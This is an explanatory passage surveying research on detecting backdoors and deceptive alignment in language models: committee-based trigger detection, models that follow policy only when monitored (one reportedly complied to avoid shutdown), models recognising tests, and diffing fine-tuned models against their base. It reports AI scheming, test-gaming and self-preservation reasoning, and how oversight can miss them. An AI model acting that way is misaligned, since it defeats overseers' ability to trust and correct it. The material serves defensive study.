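The defender can inspect the function and run it on random inputs, but never sees the other function. The defender must recognize a trigger when it arrives. Finding a planted change by search before a trigger arrives can be infeasible, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that some changes are undetectable even with unlimited computing power.

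The trigger must be random because if the attacker could choose it, the defender would have no way to tell which function has the backdoor. The attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original. The attacker must also choose *f* before learning the trigger. Otherwise, they could start with a function that already has an exception at the trigger and make *f*\* by removing it.

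The defender's strategy is to predict what the original function would have answered:

1. Run the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Learn a new function from these examples alone, and use it to predict the output for the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples.
4. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output, treat the input as a trigger.

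This is a committee of copies relearned from the suspect function's outputs. Some of those outputs may be wrong, so each copy's sample has to be small enough that most samples contain no changed inputs. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples per copy. If the attacker changed one input in a million, that is 200,000 examples, and each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing a changed input. With samples ten times as large, up to 86% would contain one, and most of the copies could learn the planted behaviour.

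Samples that are too small cause the opposite problem, because the copies then learn too little to predict anything. The best confidence the defender can guarantee reflects both limits:

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its richness, and Θ omits constant factors. Suppose *d* is 1,000. If the attacker changed one input in a million, *d*ε is 0.001 and the defender wins about 99.9% of the time, ignoring constants, or at least 98.5% with the constants in the proof. If the attacker changed one input in 1,000, *d*ε is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing better than chance. Each copy would then have only about 200 examples to learn a class of dimension 1,000.

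So the defence works best against the rarest changes, which ordinary testing is least likely to find. A random audit of about 3,000 inputs can find a change that affects one input in 1,000.

Taking a majority vote among the copies removes errors caused by an unlucky draw of contaminated samples, but not errors the copies share because the examples leave the same answer unclear. The strategy also can't detect an accidental error in the original function. If *f* already labels American tanks in sunny photos as Soviet, copies that learn from its outputs will too.

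### Limits on computation and on the analogy

The exact strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if a class can be learned efficiently, it can be defended efficiently, using an ordinary learning algorithm to produce the copies. The converse is false. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some very rich classes have no efficient defence. ARC's essay *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that these classes are essentially as expressive as neural networks. This impossibility result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that defending an ordinary trained network is infeasible.

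Some defences do not need a committee of models. If the model is a decision tree of limited size and the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the branches an input passes through, because a rare exception must lie at the end of an unusually long path.

The cryptographic limit also doesn't apply to every way of planting a behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that reach a model only through the labels of tampered training data. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can relearn the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. But the examples must include triggering inputs, which a developer usually doesn't have before release.

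ARC studied backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. The comparison is weakest where the defence relies on relearned copies rarely sampling a random trigger, because a deceptive system would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Training new copies could also reproduce whatever made the first model deceptive. ARC is more hopeful about using records of the training process, which a developer has but the defender in the game does not.

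### When every member passes the test

No attacker is needed for a model to learn to behave well only under observation. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model to follow its policy, and every training session contains signs that someone is monitoring it. Two rules fit the data equally well:

| Learned rule | Monitored session | Unmonitored session |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the policy | Follows it | Follows it |
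| Follow the policy when monitored | Follows it | May break it |

As with the tank pictures, more monitored sessions will never distinguish these rules. If every committee member learned the second rule, the members may agree in both columns. Even if some members learned each rule, the committee will agree on every input that looks monitored.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, produced this behaviour in Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. They first gave it traits that ordinary training might produce, including the aim of helping as many people as possible over time and knowledge of how oversight works. Then, in monitored sessions only, they rewarded it for following company policies that made it less helpful, such as recommending a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. Before this reward training, the model followed the policy 1 to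 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when unmonitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points.

To find the cause, the researchers gave the same reward training to a control model without the implanted traits. Monitoring made no difference to the control's behaviour in two of the three tasks. In the third it made some difference, which they attribute to the control's attitude to the policy rather than to reasoning about oversight. The traits were therefore necessary for the large effect. A committee of models that all had the traits could not have shown this.

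The size of the gap can mislead, however. Before the reward training, the sales task gave these results:

| | Followed the policy, monitored | Followed it, unmonitored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the traits | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Control | 47% | 12% | 35 points |

The control looks worse on these figures, but a language model that sorted the written reasoning by motive attributed 75% of the control's monitored compliance to simply following the policy, and 71% of the other model's to avoiding shutdown so that it could go on helping people. This evidence is lost if a model's reasoning is hidden or doesn't reflect what drives its answers. The effect reproduced fully on one other starting model and partly on a second, but not on the Nemotron models.

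### How well models recognize tests

Most safety tests are easy for models to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the records from real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) likewise found that frontier models from several companies distinguish tests from deployment well above chance.

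*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, though a model that recognizes a test when asked doesn't necessarily act on that recognition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone can't identify the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use. Running the same tests on more models doesn't remove this problem, because each score could be compatible with good or bad behavior outside the tests.

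If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each, a simple measurement of internal activations separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign that it had recognized a test. The measurement also barely helped predict which replies would mention a test.

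### Comparing a model with its base or predecessor

If every model in a committee went through the same training, a developer can add a model from before that training. This is usually the base model if the committee's models are fine-tuned, and it may be the previous version if they are new releases. The earlier model lacks anything the later training introduced, so it may disagree where the newer models all fail in the same way.

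This comparison can provide clues even when nobody knows the trigger. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a fine-tuned model and its base on the same ordinary text and compare the scores they give to every possible next token. For a token *v* after a text *x*, the difference is

Δᵛ(*x*) = (fine-tuned model's score for *v*) − (base model's score for *v*)

At each position they list the tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" were among the most frequent. One of the hidden beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and another concerned code in the programming language Kotlin. A single pass found words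 related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Someone still has to work out what behaviour the words point to and test for it.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several such comparisons on planted behaviour. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each resulting model that behaved like the base model on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in total. They compared each model with the base model and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked.

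- Comparing output scores worked as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors, but largely failed on the versions that left no trace on ordinary text.
- The best method compared the models' weights and translated the main differences into words. It ranked a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings.
- Other modifications hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the comparison of outputs, and no single method withstood both kinds.

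The result of 11 out of 12 overstates what an auditor could expect, because the researchers knew which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they were effects of the fine-tuning rather than signs of a backdoor.

Ordinary training can also make differences between models misleading. Hunter and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B towards various traits, and each time it also drifted towards its base model. Someone who compared the trained model only with its base could mistake this loss of later training for reassuring agreement.

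### How an earlier version can fail to show the change

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) shows that the result of a comparison can depend on a single setting. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and asked each version the same questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers.

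| Qwen3.5-9B | Change in answers as the harmful share rose |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on | None detected up to 75% harmful; clear at 90% |
| Reasoning off | Steady increase |

Readings of the model's internal activations also shifted steadily, so the fine-tuning had changed the model even when its answers looked the same. Kaplan found no evidence of bad intentions in the reasoning, which was about as well aligned as the answers. A developer who compared the two versions only with reasoning on could miss the change and release the model to customers who switch reasoning off to save money.

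This kind of comparison still has good arguments in its favor. Kaplan argues that if a judge has the same biases when grading both versions, they largely cancel, although a change entirely within the judge's blind spots stays hidden. The comparison can also reveal changes that nobody designed a test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can describe such differences in plain words about as well as a method that uses a model's internal features.

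Replaying real conversations can also make it harder for models to recognize the comparison as a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies in its own past conversations, it labelled only 5.1% of the results as tests, about the same as for real use. They also replayed predecessors' conversations with newer models. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, this replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with only 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour before. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay's estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming no change.

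Replaying old conversations doesn't help if the newer model fails only when it encounters something those conversations lack, such as a new tool. Replay also still misses very rare failures.

The more basic objection is that an earlier model may already have the suspected trait. Heidari and colleagues found that the base versions of two Olmo models could already distinguish tests from real use internally before any fine-tuning, and that later training sharpened the distinction. A base model is therefore not a clean standard for test awareness, though it can still help to show whether later training changed what a model does with that awareness. A predecessor that went through similar monitored training is an even weaker standard, because it may have learned the same rule. A base model also hasn't been trained as an assistant, so it will differ from the finished model on many harmless inputs,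 and someone would have to sort through them all.

A developer who suspects a stage of training should keep the version of the model from just before it, and train a control that goes through the same stage without the suspected ingredient. The developer can then run these two and the suspect model on replayed conversations, with reasoning on and off, to separate the effect of that ingredient from the effects of training in general. If only the suspect model behaves differently, people still have to judge whether the difference is a fault. If all three behave alike, the ingredient may be harmless, or the conversations may still have contained signs that they were being observed.
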